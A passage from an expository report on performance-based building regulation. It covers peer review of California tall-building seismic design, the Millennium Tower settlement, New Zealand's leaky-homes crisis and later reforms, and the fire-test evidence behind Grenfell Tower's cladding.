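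The next step is the code-level check, which is an ordinary prescriptive design apart from the listed exceptions. The code allows a tower to be damaged in a severe earthquake. Engineers calculate the force on an imaginary tower that never yields, then divide it by a factor called R, which reflects how far the real structure can deform without breaking. If the calculated force is 17,000 kips, an R of 8.5, the highest that AB-083 allows, reduces the design force to 2,000 kips. The code also sets a minimum force. A structure qualifies for the reduction through details such as closely spaced column ties. The engineer of the five-storey buildings used the reduced force but left out the steel that justifies it.

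The code-level check also limits drift, the distance that one floor moves sideways relative to the floor below. The check gives the tower roughly the strength and stiffness of a conventional building. This is the bulletin's practical way around the difficulty of proving that a design is equivalent to a code that guarantees no particular performance.

The service-level check uses a moderate earthquake that occurs about every 43 years on average, which gives it a 50 percent chance of occurring in any 30 years. The structure must remain essentially elastic, meaning that it returns to its original shape, though the analysis may show minor yielding and repairable cracks. The department expects the cladding to be undamaged and the exits usable, but the engineer need not check every such part.

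For the severe earthquake, the engineer runs a nonlinear analysis of a three-dimensional model. The analysis must use at least seven pairs of ground motions, each pair recording shaking in two horizontal directions. Some must include the strong pulse that buildings near a fault can receive. The model must include every element that materially affects the response, even one that the engineer does not count on to resist earthquakes. This rule would cover the half-height walls that Searer and colleagues found missing from one model.

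The engineer decides in advance which parts will yield, typically the short beams over doorways in the core and the foot of the core walls. Their yielding limits the forces on everything else, which the engineer makes strong enough to stay nearly elastic. The peak drift in each storey, averaged over all the simulation runs, must not exceed 3 percent of the storey's height, or 3.6 inches for a 10-foot storey.

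At the end of the review, the reviewer signs a statement that, in their professional opinion, the elements they reviewed are equivalent in strength, durability and seismic resistance to those of a prescriptive design.

### What a nonlinear analysis computes

The program used for the severe-earthquake check, a nonlinear response-history analysis, solves one equation for the whole building over and over, often hundreds of times for each second of shaking:

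mass × acceleration + damping force + structural resistance = −mass × ground acceleration

The acceleration on the left is that of the building relative to the ground. Damping is the energy the building loses as it sways. Resistance is the difficult term because it depends on what has already happened to each wall and beam, so the program has to update it at every step.

Each run gives a history of force and deformation for every part of the building, which engineers reduce to a few design values. For parts that can yield safely, AB-083 allows engineers to use the average over the runs. For parts that break suddenly, such as a wall failing in shear, they must allow for the spread between runs, typically by adding one standard deviation to the average. Suppose seven runs give shear forces in a wall of 8, 8.5, 9, 9.5, 10, 11 and 14 thousand kips. The average is 10 and the standard deviation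 is about 2, so the wall must resist 12 thousand kips, although the force in one run exceeds that.

Nonlinear analysis can reveal that a tower's core is too weak in shear, a problem that prescriptive design tends to miss. A tower sways in several patterns at once, some slow and some quick. Yielding at the base of the core limits the force from the slow sway but does much less to limit the shear from the quick vibrations. Prescriptive design divides all of these forces by the same response modification factor, R, so it can underestimate the shear that the core must resist.

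The results are sensitive to the inputs, especially once parts of the building yield. Suppose a storey moves 1 inch before yielding at a push of 100 units, then another inch for every 5 units beyond that. A push of 102 units moves it 1.4 inches and a push of 107 moves it 2.4 inches, so 5 percent more push produces 71 percent more movement. Before the storey yields, the same increase would produce only 5 percent more movement.

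An earthquake reverses direction before a single push can run its full course, so real results are less tidy. Damage from one push can shift the movement to a different storey in the next, and the weight of a leaning tower pushes it further over. The inputs are also uncertain, because engineers must estimate how much cracked concrete softens, how much the soil gives and how much damping to assume. AB-083 caps damping at 5 percent unless the engineer can justify more. Searer and colleagues warn that, far beyond the elastic limit, small variations in such assumptions can produce very large differences in the result.

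### The chance of collapse

AB-083 requires an "acceptably low probability of collapse" in the severe earthquake but gives no number. The number comes from ASCE 7, which sets the severe earthquake at most sites so that an ordinary code-compliant building has about a 1 percent chance of collapsing in 50 years. If that earthquake strikes, the building's chance of collapse is supposed to be no more than about 10 percent. Near very active faults, the standard caps the shaking that engineers must design for, so the risk can be higher.

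Seven simulations are too few to measure a tower's probability of collapse. If each had a one-in-ten chance of showing a collapse, there would still be a 48 percent chance that none of them did (0.9⁷). ASCE 7 has required at least eleven ground motions since its 2016 edition, which lowers that chance to 31 percent. Engineers therefore check for collapse in a severe earthquake indirectly, by assuming that a tower is unlikely to collapse if its average drift stays under 3 percent and its brittle parts have strength to spare.

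### Los Angeles and the PEER guidelines

Los Angeles uses a procedure written by a council of local tall-building engineers. LADBS approved the 2017 edition in a bulletin that year, and the council has since published others, including one in 2023. According to LADBS's summary, the procedure has the same 43-year check and a collapse check for an earthquake expected about once in 2,500 years, but no separate code-level check like San Francisco's. Designers elsewhere may have to do both a code-level and a service-level analysis. GeoEngineers' *White Paper Aims to Streamline Seismic Design Process for Tall Buildings* describes a paper in the 2023 edition that sets out when the code-level analysis is stricter, so that engineers can skip the service-level one.

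Los Angeles has unusually detailed rules on reviewers. LADBS's *Structural / Seismic Peer Review Protocol* (2020) requires a panel made up of a licensed structural engineer and a licensed geotechnical engineer, who specializes in soils and foundations. Buildings of more than 40 storeys, or with unusual structures or materials, also need a university professor who does testing and research. The city recommends reviewers from its roster, and the project team chooses the panel from them. Reviewers are ineligible if they have been in litigation with the project team, have bid unsuccessfully for the project, or are working on any project with a member of the team.

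The reviewers must attend the meetings in person or by conference call and cannot hand their main tasks to junior staff. All communication between them and the designers, including phone calls, goes through city staff. They issue three letters, accepting first the design criteria, then the ground motions, and finally the design. Developers can ask for early approval of the foundation and basement so that construction can begin.

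The Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center (PEER) published guidelines for the whole process in 2010, as more engineers began to depart from the prescriptive rules. The second edition, *Guidelines for Performance-Based Seismic Design of Tall Buildings* (2017), recommends using them for building approval only with independent review. The building official instructs the reviewers and has the final say on who they are and what they examine. In their closing report, the reviewers give an opinion on whether the design generally conforms to its Basis of Design, the document that sets out the project's goals and limits.

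Reviewers in San Francisco compare a proposed tower with a building that follows the prescriptive code, while reviewers in Los Angeles and under the PEER guidelines compare it with criteria they helped set earlier. STRUCTURE magazine calls such criteria the de facto code for the project. Once the criteria are set, much of the remaining review resembles a plan check, because the reviewer compares calculated results with agreed limits. The hardest judgments come at the start, before the engineer has designed the building in detail. According to PEER's commentary, raising new general issues late is generally unfair to the engineer, unless the issues are critical.

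PEER also requires the engineer to report substantive changes made after the review to the official, who can send them back to the reviewers. The Hyatt's second rod and Citicorp's bolts were changes of this kind. The rule works only if the engineer recognises that a change matters, and the Hyatt's engineer thought the new rods were basically the same as the old ones.

### The supporters' case

Ron Klemencic, president of a Seattle firm that designs tall buildings, told ENR that the main result of the performance-based approach was "significantly improved tall buildings in seismic zones". The same article, *Skyscraper Performance-Design Anxiety Is Turning Into Cautious Optimism*, reports that the approach can make towers of 240 feet or more cheaper and faster to build. James Malley, another structural engineer, called the second edition of PEER's seismic design guide "a significant step forward",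 according to The Construction Specifier's *Strengthening a structural seismic design guide*.

STRUCTURE magazine makes the fullest argument for peer review. Reviewers let engineers use new materials and research before the code covers them, and they keep departures from the code within reason. If the review starts during conceptual design, reviewers and designers can settle major disagreements while changes are still cheap, and the review adds little to the project's cost. Starting late can force a redesign.

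Klemencic and Malley work in the field they praise, but at least one regulator supports their view. LADBS expects the procedure, properly applied, to produce safer and cheaper designs than the prescriptive rules do, with more confidence in how they will perform. These are predictions based on analysis and design experience, because no earthquake in California has yet allowed a comparison of towers designed under the two approaches.

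### Five reviews

Searer and colleagues called peer-reviewed performance-based projects some of the most frightening under construction in 2008. Their five case histories include the addition whose model left out the half-height walls and the five-storey buildings with the missing steel. In the addition project, the original drawings showed that the ties in the existing columns were too far apart, and some of the columns already had cracks, probably from an earlier earthquake. After the outside party pointed out that the walls were missing from the model, the engineer calculated that a wall would slide before a column broke, but the calculation ignored the way the frame locked the walls in place. The reviewers accepted it and approved the project.

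In a third case, an insurer was to pay for repairs to two earthquake-damaged 14-storey buildings. The cost of the proposed work grew from $10–20 million to more than $140 million, over twice the cost of two new buildings. One of the three reviewers objected to the design philosophy and was taken off the panel. Another supported the engineer of record's claim that the steel frame was too brittle, but later admitted under oath that he had not looked at the drawings independently until after the project. The third, an academic, ran a large testing programme for the project that brought his department hundreds of thousands of dollars.

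In the fourth case, an earthquake had damaged a nine-storey concrete building, and a city ordinance required the owner to strengthen it. The owner's engineer proposed one new wall. The city's reviewer found this inadequate, and the owner demanded a second opinion. The city offered to choose from three engineers nominated by the owner, but the owner named only one, who had close professional ties to the engineer of record. This second reviewer found nothing wrong, and the city, having agreed to abide by the second opinion, could not require more work.

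The review worked in the fifth case, an 18-storey residence hall. An independent panel approved the design and let the designers drop a prescriptive rule only where analysis showed that the building did not need it. Years later, during a lawsuit over water leaks, a consultant found that a small part of the foundation slab had less steel than the code's minimum, and proposed closing the surrounding streets and propping the building with huge braces. Other engineers later showed that the missing steel did not affect the building's overall performance, but the litigation lasted years. A design that meets a fixed rule is easier to defend in court than one that experts judged to be safe, because other experts can dispute that judgment.

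These cases differ from the reviews that California's cities now run for new towers. Three of the five involve existing buildings, while AB-083 covers only new ones, and all five predate the current Los Angeles protocol and the PEER guidelines.

### How far the rules follow the critics' advice

Searer and colleagues call above all for reviewers to be independent. They argue that where peer review replaces plan check, the city should hire, instruct and pay the reviewer, even if it recovers the cost from the owner. The building official should settle disputes personally instead of bringing in a second reviewer. The reviewer should get the engineer's actual computer model, and ideally the reviewer and engineer should agree on software before design begins. A reviewer who cannot afford a full nonlinear analysis should still make independent approximate calculations. The contract should define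 the scope of the review and its limits, and a reviewer hired to examine one component should still check the loads on it.

California's rules adopt only part of this. City of San José's *Structural Peer Review Guidelines* (2023) provide a third example to set beside Los Angeles and PEER:

| Remedy | Los Angeles | San José | PEER guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| City controls the choice of reviewer | Project team chooses from names the city recommends | City picks one of at least three teams the owner proposes | City has the final decision |
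| City hires and pays the reviewer | No, the owner does | No, the owner does | No, the commentary assumes the owner pays |
| Reviewer examines the model | Modelling is in the scope | Modelling is in the scope | Yes, reviewers' staff usually check it in the software |
| Reviewer makes independent calculations | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Scope is defined | Published list | Published list | Minimum list, which the city can extend |

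San Francisco may choose from a list of pre-qualified reviewers that it keeps, according to a contracting document from its Department of Building Inspection (2022). In Los Angeles, the owner pays the panel, but the city limits the owner's influence by routing all communication through its staff and stating that the panel works on the city's behalf. In San José, the reviewer still negotiates payment with the owner.

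The largest gap is that California does not require independent calculations. Florida required them, and its reviewer built a separate model of the Miami bridge, but the review left out the joint that failed. Such a rule helps only if it covers the parts most likely to fail. Without one, a California panel with little time could rely on the engineer's results, as two of Searer and colleagues' panels did.

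The guidelines also leave some doubt about who is responsible. PEER states that the engineer of record is solely responsible for the design, but acknowledges that in practice the peer review often serves as the plan review of the earthquake system, even where contracts state otherwise. If the reviewers and the city each assume that the other is checking the details, nobody may check them.

### The Millennium Tower

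A peer review can be thorough and still miss a problem outside its scope. The Millennium Tower, a 645-foot residential building in San Francisco, opened in 2009. By late 2017 it had sunk at least 16 inches and tilted at least 2 inches to the northwest, according to the ENR article *San Francisco Issues Rules for High-Rise Foundations* (2017; AIKTC Central Library copy). The tower's piles ended in sand well above bedrock, and its weight, not an earthquake, compressed the clay below.

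The outside reviewers of the tower's design were structural engineers, and the city did not then require a geotechnical specialist. Even under PEER's later guidelines, review usually covers the earthquake design. It generally excludes how the building carries its own weight, and often excludes wind, which may control the design of many tall buildings. The earthquake model represents the soil with stiffness values from the project's own geotechnical engineer, which describe how the ground deforms during a minute or so of shaking. Estimating how far clay will compress over ten years takes a different calculation, which an independent geotechnical engineer could have checked.

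In November 2017 San Francisco issued interim rules for all new buildings of 240 feet or more, including those that follow the prescriptive code. The rules added geotechnical engineers to the review panels, with more than one for sites on the worst soils. Owners must also monitor settlement for ten years after completion and report to the city every year, according to *New guidance for San Francisco high-rise foundations*. The city can then compare the measurements with the designer's prediction. In 2023 contractors finished adding 18 piles down to bedrock along two sides of the Millennium Tower.

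The Applied Technology Council found in 2019 that San Francisco's minimum requirements still did not address all of the city's ground conditions, and that the code did not yet include local engineers' best practices. It recommended criteria for calculating settlement, more geotechnical expertise among the staff of the Department of Building Inspection, and a checklist for the reports that staff receive. The department's *Administrative Bulletins* (2022) include a separate bulletin on foundation reports for tall buildings. San José's list for reviewers includes foundation movement and wind.

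The usual review also does not cover how soon people can return after an earthquake. The council estimated that a tower designed to current standards, including AB-083, might need two to six months of repairs after a major earthquake. Under San Francisco's tentative goals, even three months is too long for major employers. A review can correctly conclude that a tower is unlikely to collapse, but its residents could still be without homes for half a year.

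### What earthquakes have tested

No severe earthquake has struck downtown San Francisco or Los Angeles since AB-083 appeared in 2008, so engineers can only predict how the newest towers there would perform in one. The Applied Technology Council cites a federal estimate of a 72 percent chance that an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater will strike the San Francisco area before 2043.

Laboratories have tested many of the structural parts of tall buildings, and AB-083 requires engineers to use suitable test results or analyses to justify the modelled behaviour of each nonlinear element. But a test of one beam or wall cannot show how load will redistribute through a whole tower as damage spreads.

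Earthquakes have also exposed errors in conventional design. The 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles damaged dozens of buildings with welded steel frames, a type that engineers had trusted. In most cases the walls and finishes showed no sign of the damage. San Francisco did not consistently inspect its steel buildings after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. The few instruments downtown recorded weaker shaking in that earthquake than the levels that damaged connections at Northridge, but other observations suggest that some areas shook harder. The council concluded that some of the city's steel buildings may have undiscovered damage.

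Los Angeles now requires its panels to review where designers place seismographs and other monitoring equipment, and San Francisco has a bulletin on earthquake instruments in new buildings. After the next large earthquake, engineers will be able to run their original models with the recorded ground motion and compare each tower's predicted and actual movement.

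## New Zealand's performance-based code and its leaky homes

Tens of thousands of New Zealand houses failed to keep out the rain. A tower in San Francisco may stand for a century before an earthquake tests its design, but rain tested these houses regularly. Even so, the official inquiry into leaking houses came nine years after the country's performance-based code took effect in January 1993.

Before 1993, councils adopted national standards as by-laws, often with alterations. Builders had complained since the late 1970s that these rules were heavy-handed, and the government spent much of the 1980s reviewing them. Brent Layton points out in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the change was not rushed.

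The Building Act 1991 introduced a single national code made up of performance requirements. Its sponsors wanted building to become more innovative and efficient. The old standards remained as "acceptable solutions", but anyone could propose an "alternative solution" instead. The Act also ended the councils' monopoly on approving plans and inspecting work by letting private certifiers compete with them. Peter Mumford, a government policy adviser who wrote a doctoral thesis on the case, says in *Best Practice Regulation* (2011) that other countries kept more of their prescriptive rules when they made similar changes.

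The code required exterior walls to keep out water that could damage the building, and structural frames to last at least 50 years. Council staff or a private certifier had to decide from drawings whether a new kind of wall would meet these requirements. They could consult experts or take doubtful cases to the Building Industry Authority, the national body set up under the Act.

### How the walls rotted

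From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses with plastered walls, balconies and no eaves became popular with buyers in the big cities. Leaving off the eaves let builders fit a larger house on an expensive plot. The walls were usually stucco, fibre cement or plaster-coated polystyrene over a timber frame, often with no gap between the cladding and the timber.

A conventional house had several defences against rain. Its eaves kept much of the water off the walls. Water that got past the cladding could usually drain or dry out, and preservative in the timber slowed any rot.

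The Mediterranean houses had none of these. Wind drove rain into cracks and joints, many of which depended on sealant and a textured coating to keep water out. With no cavity to drain through, the water stayed against the frame, and the coating slowed its drying. A 1995 change to the national timber standard had allowed builders to use untreated radiata pine, which rots quickly when it stays damp.

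Designers adopted the new style and the industry adopted untreated timber at different times and for different reasons. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012), a conference paper from an economic research institute, describes a gradual drift in which buildings lost one defence after another. People expected each change to be safe but had not tested it. Even those who warned about a particular change did not foresee how the changes would combine. A wall without eaves but with a drained cavity and a treated frame might have leaked for decades with little harm.

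A checker could have caught many of these walls by asking where water would go once it got in. In *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, Mosley (2025), a former local government manager, reviews the findings of the official inquiry, known as the Hunn report. The inquiry found that some builders left no way for water to escape or for wet parts to dry. Some also omitted or misused flashings, the strips that cover joints and edges. Builders told the inquiry that these features added little to the cost of a house.

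Councils had granted consents on drawings with too little detail about flashings, and had certified houses as meeting the code without completing the inspections. Officials could have sent back a drawing that showed no flashing over a window without knowing how well polystyrene cladding performs.

### Why nobody noticed for years

Rot inside a plastered wall can't be seen until it is well advanced. The first sign might be a stain beside a window, and a builder would probably respond by resealing the window. Zuccollo and Hensen point out that a leak looked like one faulty component, so builders had no reason to question the whole wall.

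In some houses, the damage took much longer to appear. Around 2000, builders put up 61 townhouses in Mount Albert, a suburb of Auckland, with no drainage cavities and with badly detailed flashings. Private inspectors acting for the city council missed the defects, which were discovered only in 2024. By then some of the structural timber had decayed so badly that residents had to be kept away from it. Mosley reports that one unit's price fell from NZ$850,000 to about NZ$420,000, and estimates the loss across the complex at NZ$26.2 million by assuming the same fall for every unit.

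Many people knew about leaks, but nobody had the job of putting the information together. Each council saw the houses in its own district, and builders moved on to the next site. The Hunn report said that the Building Industry Authority should have done more of its own research on weathertightness. Zuccollo, Hensen and Yeabsley blame weak feedback from the councils and unclear responsibility for finding and analysing failures in *Weathertight Buildings and Performance-based Regulation*. They want a central authority to take charge of administering the code.

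This delay was expensive. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 dwellings built from 1992 to 2008 had weathertightness problems, with a consensus figure of 42,000, or about 2,500 for each year of building. It put the cost of repairs and related expenses at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices, about NZ$270,000 per dwelling. On these averages, catching the problem a year earlier would have saved about NZ$660 million.

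### What the change in rules cost

Layton objects to treating NZ$11.3 billion as the cost of the 1991 reform. PwC had calculated a repair bill, but a verdict on the reform has to compare it with what would have happened without it and count the benefits too. Layton made a rough attempt at this by adjusting the bill step by step:

| Adjustment | Cost, NZ$ billion |
|---|---|
| PwC's estimate, in 2008 prices | 11.3 |
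| Convert to 1991 prices, since residential building prices had risen 102 percent | 5.6 |
| Discount to 1991 at 8 percent a year | 1.9 |
| Remove 23 percent for leaks that would have happened anyway | 1.46 |
| Remove sales tax, which only moves money to the government | 1.30 |
| Add 10 percent for buildings other than homes | 1.43 |

Discounting gives less weight to money spent later. Layton assumed that owners would spread the repairs evenly from 1993 to 2020, and the Treasury recommended the 8 percent rate. The 23 percent represents three of the 13 years the regime lasted, on the assumption that the problem would have taken three years to recognise under the old system.

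New Zealand put up buildings worth NZ$77.44 billion, in 1991 prices, between 1993 and 2005. Layton divides the cost by this figure:

required gain = 1.43 ÷ 77.44 = about 1.8 percent

The reform could have paid for itself despite the leaks if the new rules made building more than about 1.8 percent more productive on average. Zuccollo and Hensen repeat the figure as 1.8 percent a year, but Layton means an average gain of 1.8 percent of the value of everything built.

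That calculation discounts the repairs but not the building work. If the work was spread evenly over the 13 years, discounting it the same way reduces its value from NZ$77.44 billion to about NZ$40 billion and raises the required gain to about 3.5 percent. At a discount rate of 4 percent instead of 8, the repair cost is about NZ$2.3 billion and the required gain is a little over 4 percent.

The number of leaking buildings matters even more. Mosley cites building experts who put the damage at NZ$23 billion for 89,000 buildings. That would double the required gain to about 7 percent at Layton's discount rate. The deduction for leaks that would have happened anyway is also a guess, and without it the cost in the table would be a little over NZ$1.8 billion. Layton leaves out residents' illness and stress because they are hard to price.

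Layton claims only that a net benefit is "not inconceivable", and that still holds. But he calls the required gain modest, which is harder to accept at 3.5 or 7 percent, and he gives no measurement of how much productivity rose. He also accepts that the country would have been much better off with the innovation and without the leaks.

### Whether the code was to blame

A columnist in the trade magazine Building Today, who had worked as an architect, defends the performance requirements: "Not one leaky building complied with the New Zealand Building Code." Mumford agrees that the damaged buildings broke the code and that councils were wrong to approve them. But any house that rots from a leak breaks a code that forbids damaging leaks, and the rule gave officials no way to tell beforehand which houses would rot.

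The columnist has a better argument about the cladding. He or she writes that no edition of the code before 2004 mentions face-sealed cladding, which relies on its outer surface alone to keep water out. The published solution for exterior walls barely covered three types of cladding, because its writers expected trained designers to work out anything more complicated. If so, approval of a face-sealed wall should have depended on evidence about that wall. Mumford found that apparently no one had formally assessed the risks of the new claddings, and that regulators gave more weight to encouraging innovation than to testing whether it worked.

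Peter May, a political scientist who wrote about the case in 2003, doubted that the old rules would have prevented the leaks. But in the passage Layton quotes, he thought that under those rules somebody would very likely have noticed the leaks and acted before they became a crisis. May pointed to moisture problems with new materials in British Columbia and the United States, which regulated building differently. These examples support his claim that the leaks would have happened anyway better than his claim that they would have been caught early, since British Columbia's leaking apartment blocks also became a crisis in the 1990s.

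The untreated timber is another reason not to blame performance rules alone. A change to a national standard, the kind of document the old system relied on, allowed builders to use it. Prescriptive rules can also remove a safeguard, especially if their writers consider timber separately from walls.

Mumford puts more weight on who made the decisions. Under the old system, committees of technical experts and community representatives made small changes to existing standards. The 1991 Act passed much larger decisions to councils, certifiers, designers and builders, who lacked the expertise for them. Mumford adds in the thesis *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) that the change displaced the institutions that had pooled building knowledge, and that no new ones replaced them.

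Other losses made this worse. The government had disbanded the Ministry of Works, whose architects and engineers had researched building methods, sat on standards committees and trained many leading practitioners. It had also dropped the apprentice training scheme for builders, and the Hunn report found no suitable tertiary courses for inspectors. These losses would have weakened a prescriptive system too, but such a system requires less of the people who apply it.

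Private certifiers are also often blamed. Because they compete for customers, they have a reason to be quick and agreeable, much as the reviewer of the Miami footbridge had a reason to accept a lower fee. The Mount Albert inspectors were private, but councils also approved leaking houses based on poor drawings, so competition cannot be the whole explanation.

### Treating new rules as experiments

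Mumford argues that any new system of regulation is an experiment, because nobody can predict how people will behave under it, so officials should have monitored the 1991 code from the start. He also uses the Treasury's principles for good regulation to consider how an assessor would have judged the code in the mid-1990s. It would have done well on flexibility and support for growth, but the assessor would probably have worried about the lack of evidence behind decisions, the lack of feedback and the skills of the people deciding. These warning signs are easier to pick out in hindsight, and Mumford asks whether a general checklist might miss something fundamental.

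His thesis proposes either improving expert judgement or treating new technologies as explicit experiments. Zuccollo, Hensen and Yeabsley also recommend experiments that limit how many people are exposed to a failure. Suppose the authorities had allowed a new cladding on 500 houses and required inspectors to open up a sample of walls after three winters. Even if every house had failed, the repairs would have cost about NZ$135 million at PwC's average cost per house.

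Some walls might have passed such a trial and rotted later, and someone would have had to insure the 500 owners. According to the thesis, both of its strategies may be difficult to carry out. If they fail, the thesis suggests returning to small steps and trial and error in high-risk areas, even though this would slow innovation.

### The 2004 Act

The Building Act 2004 kept the performance-based approach but applied it more cautiously. Councils now had to be accredited as building consent authorities, and an outside body assessed their skills, resources and procedures. Private organisations could still apply, but only if they had arrangements to protect consumers. When Layton wrote in 2011, 69 councils had registered and no private organisation had.

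More detailed acceptable solutions followed, and builders now put face-sealed cladding over a cavity. The Building Today columnist calls this an understandable overreaction and complains that officials and designers treat the published methods as a cookbook and seldom try to do better. But officials who have seen the consequences of a wrong judgement have good reason to follow the published methods.

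Accreditation did not settle who was responsible for making sure a building was sound. A government review in 2009 found that many designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, while many builders thought it was the consent authority's.

### Who pays for a wrong approval

New Zealand applies joint and several liability, under which an owner can recover the whole loss from any party at fault. Suppose a leaking house needs NZ$300,000 of repairs, and a court blames the builder for 60 percent, the designer for 20 percent and the council for 20 percent. If the builder's and designer's companies no longer exist, the council pays all NZ$300,000.

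This happened often, because many building companies had closed by the time the walls rotted, leaving councils as what Layton calls the "last person standing". In 2010 the Court of Appeal confirmed that councils owed a duty of care to homeowners, including owners who did not live in their houses. Parliament responded in 2011 with a scheme in which the national government and a participating council would each pay 25 percent of approved repair costs. Owners who joined gave up the right to sue either of them. In the example, each would pay NZ$75,000 and the owner would have to find the other NZ$150,000, possibly through a government-guaranteed loan.

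Layton worries that such rescues encourage people to take risks at the taxpayer's expense. He suggests that councils check only for dangers to health and safety and leave buyers to judge quality, as they do with used cars. But a buyer cannot see inside a wall, and Zuccollo and Hensen report that buyers generally thought the council was certifying the house as weathertight.

Owners who discover the damage late may get nothing. The law bars claims more than ten years after the act or omission that caused the damage, so the Mount Albert owners were more than a decade too late. Mosley argues that the limit gives builders a reason to make cladding that lasts ten years, and wants a tribunal that could set the limit aside for systemic failures.

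### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Christopher Luxon's government set out to make building faster and cheaper. It removed the need for a building consent for granny flats through a bill that reached its second reading in October 2025 (Scoop, *Building And Construction (Small Stand-alone Dwellings) Amendment Bill*, 2025). Since 7 September 2026, plumbers and drainlayers have been able to apply for permission to certify their own work. Simon Watts, the building minister, announced this in a speech (New Zealand Government, *Speech*, 2026). He also said that inspectors had completed 97.8 percent of about 87,000 inspections within three working days in the June quarter, though this figure does not measure how many defects they found.

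The Building Amendment Bill, a larger change, is still before Parliament and had its first reading on 2 July 2026. It would introduce proportionate liability, so that each party pays only for its own share of the fault. In the example, the council would pay NZ$60,000, and the owner would have to recover the other NZ$240,000 elsewhere. To protect owners, the bill would require warranties on most new homes and on renovations worth NZ$100,000 or more, and professional indemnity insurance for designers and engineers.

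Chris Penk, then the building minister, said in the New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026) that councils had been paying for defects they did not cause. Watts argues that joint liability also makes the parties too cautious. But the same liability applied in the 1990s, when councils approved thousands of leaking houses, and it seems to have made them cautious only after the claims arrived, about a decade after caution was needed.

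The bill therefore relies heavily on insurers. An insurer has a reason to charge careless builders more or refuse to cover them, but it needs to know how often a design fails, and in the 1990s nobody knew how often the new walls would. A warranty also helps only if defects are found before it expires, and the Mount Albert defects took 24 years to be discovered. A ministry manager sees signs that more firms may offer the warranties, with some interest from Australia, according to interest.co.nz's *Mandatory home warranties*.

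MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill introduced to support faster, fairer building system* (2026) invited submissions until 15 November, and New Zealand Parliament's *Building Amendment Bill* (2026) gives 29 December as the date for the select committee's report. Between those dates, the government lost its majority when the final count of the 7 November election gave the three coalition parties 65 of 130 seats, as News Wire's *Final New Zealand election count leaves the coalition one seat short* (2026) reports. Luxon needs the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power, so the bill's passage is uncertain.

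Luxon's National Party also promised during the campaign to write producer statements into the Building Act. In these statements, qualified experts declare that work complies with the code, and consent authorities would have to accept any that met set requirements. The licensed engineer who certified the Miami footbridge in Florida had left the joints out of the review. A New Zealand council might have to accept a similar statement unless the requirements obliged experts to state what they had checked.

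## Grenfell Tower and building control in England

New Zealand's councils approved leaking walls on almost no evidence of how they would perform. The team that refurbished Grenfell Tower, a 1970s block of council flats in west London, had certificates and fire-test results for its new walls, but much of that evidence was misleading. On 14 June 2017, a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen spread into the cladding, reached the roof about half an hour after the first emergency call, and killed 72 people. According to BBC News' *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*, all the victims were dead or unconscious from toxic gases, mainly carbon monoxide, before the flames reached them.

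The *Phase 2 Report* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024) contains the final findings of the public inquiry into the fire. The inquiry had no power to decide criminal or civil liability, and some of the firms it criticised dispute its conclusions. The Metropolitan Police opened a separate criminal investigation.

### The requirement and the guidance beneath it

England replaced most of its prescriptive building rules with performance requirements in 1985. Under Requirement B4, external walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire" over their surface and from one building to another, taking into account the building's height, use and position. The requirement does not define "adequately" by temperature, time or distance.

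A government manual called Approved Document B explains how to meet the requirement. It has a weaker status than New Zealand's acceptable solutions, which councils must accept. An English builder who follows the guidance has evidence of compliance but can still breach the requirement.

For a building with a floor 18 metres or more above the ground, the guidance in force during the refurbishment let designers either choose materials with the right fire classifications or show that the whole wall passed a large-scale fire test. In 2014 an industry group, the Building Control Alliance, published advice that also accepted a desktop assessment, in which a fire expert gives an opinion on whether an untested wall would pass.

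### Classified materials

Grenfell's outer panels were two thin sheets of aluminium with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that releases about as much heat as petrol, weight for weight, when burned. The guidance required the outer surface to reach Class 0 or a European equivalent. Laboratories awarded these grades using small tests of how quickly flame spread over a sample and how much heat it gave off. Aluminium can protect the plastic behind it in a small test, so a panel with a polyethylene core could get a good grade.

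A separate paragraph required insulation and "filler material" to be of limited combustibility, meaning that they hardly burn. After the fire, the government said "filler material" included the panels' core. Many designers had taken the term to mean only material packed inside the wall, since a panel's core is not obviously a filler.

The government had reason to fix this wording long before 2017. In 1999, after a fatal fire in a Scottish tower block, a committee of MPs recommended that cladding systems either be entirely non-combustible or pass a large-scale test. In 2001 the government commissioned tests that included panels with a polyethylene core, which burned violently. Moore-Bick and colleagues found that officials kept the results confidential and neither warned the industry nor tightened the guidance.

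The evidence about the panel used at Grenfell was also wrong. Its manufacturer, Arconic, sold it flat, for riveting to the wall, or folded into trays called cassettes, the form used on the tower. In a 2005 fire test the cassettes performed far worse than the riveted panels. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that certifies building products, did not see that result. Its 2008 certificate stated that the panel could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface and did not warn about the cassettes. The inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger, and that the BBA's incompetence and eagerness to please its customers had helped the concealment succeed.

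Arconic's French subsidiary rejected this. It said that the panel was safe to use as a building material and legal to sell in Britain, and that the company had not misled any certification body, customer or member of the public.

Most of the insulation was a plastic foam, Celotex RS5000, and a small amount was another foam, Kingspan K15. Neither was of limited combustibility, so the wall could not comply by the classified-materials route, however "filler" was interpreted.

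### The large-scale fire test

In the large-scale test, set out in British Standard 8414, technicians build a complete section of wall more than eight metres high. They burn a stack of timber in an opening at its foot to imitate a fire breaking out of a flat. The wall fails if the temperature five metres above the opening rises by more than 600°C, for at least 30 seconds, within 15 minutes of the fire reaching a lower set of sensors. It also fails if flames climb over the top of the rig and the technicians have to stop the test.

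A pass applies only to walls with the same panels, insulation, gaps and barriers as the one tested. Kingspan passed with one wall containing K15 in 2005 and then marketed the foam as suitable for tall buildings in general. Moore-Bick and colleagues found that the company knew this claim was false. Kingspan later changed the product, and walls containing the new version failed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008, but the company kept selling it.

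Celotex wanted a share of the same market. In early 2014, a wall containing its foam failed a fire test. The company added fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards at critical positions for a second test that May, and the wall passed. The test report did not mention the boards, and Celotex advertised the foam for buildings over 18 metres. The inquiry called this a dishonest scheme and found that staff at the laboratory, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), were complicit. At the hearings, a former Celotex employee had said that the laboratory's test manager knew about the boards, but the manager denied it.

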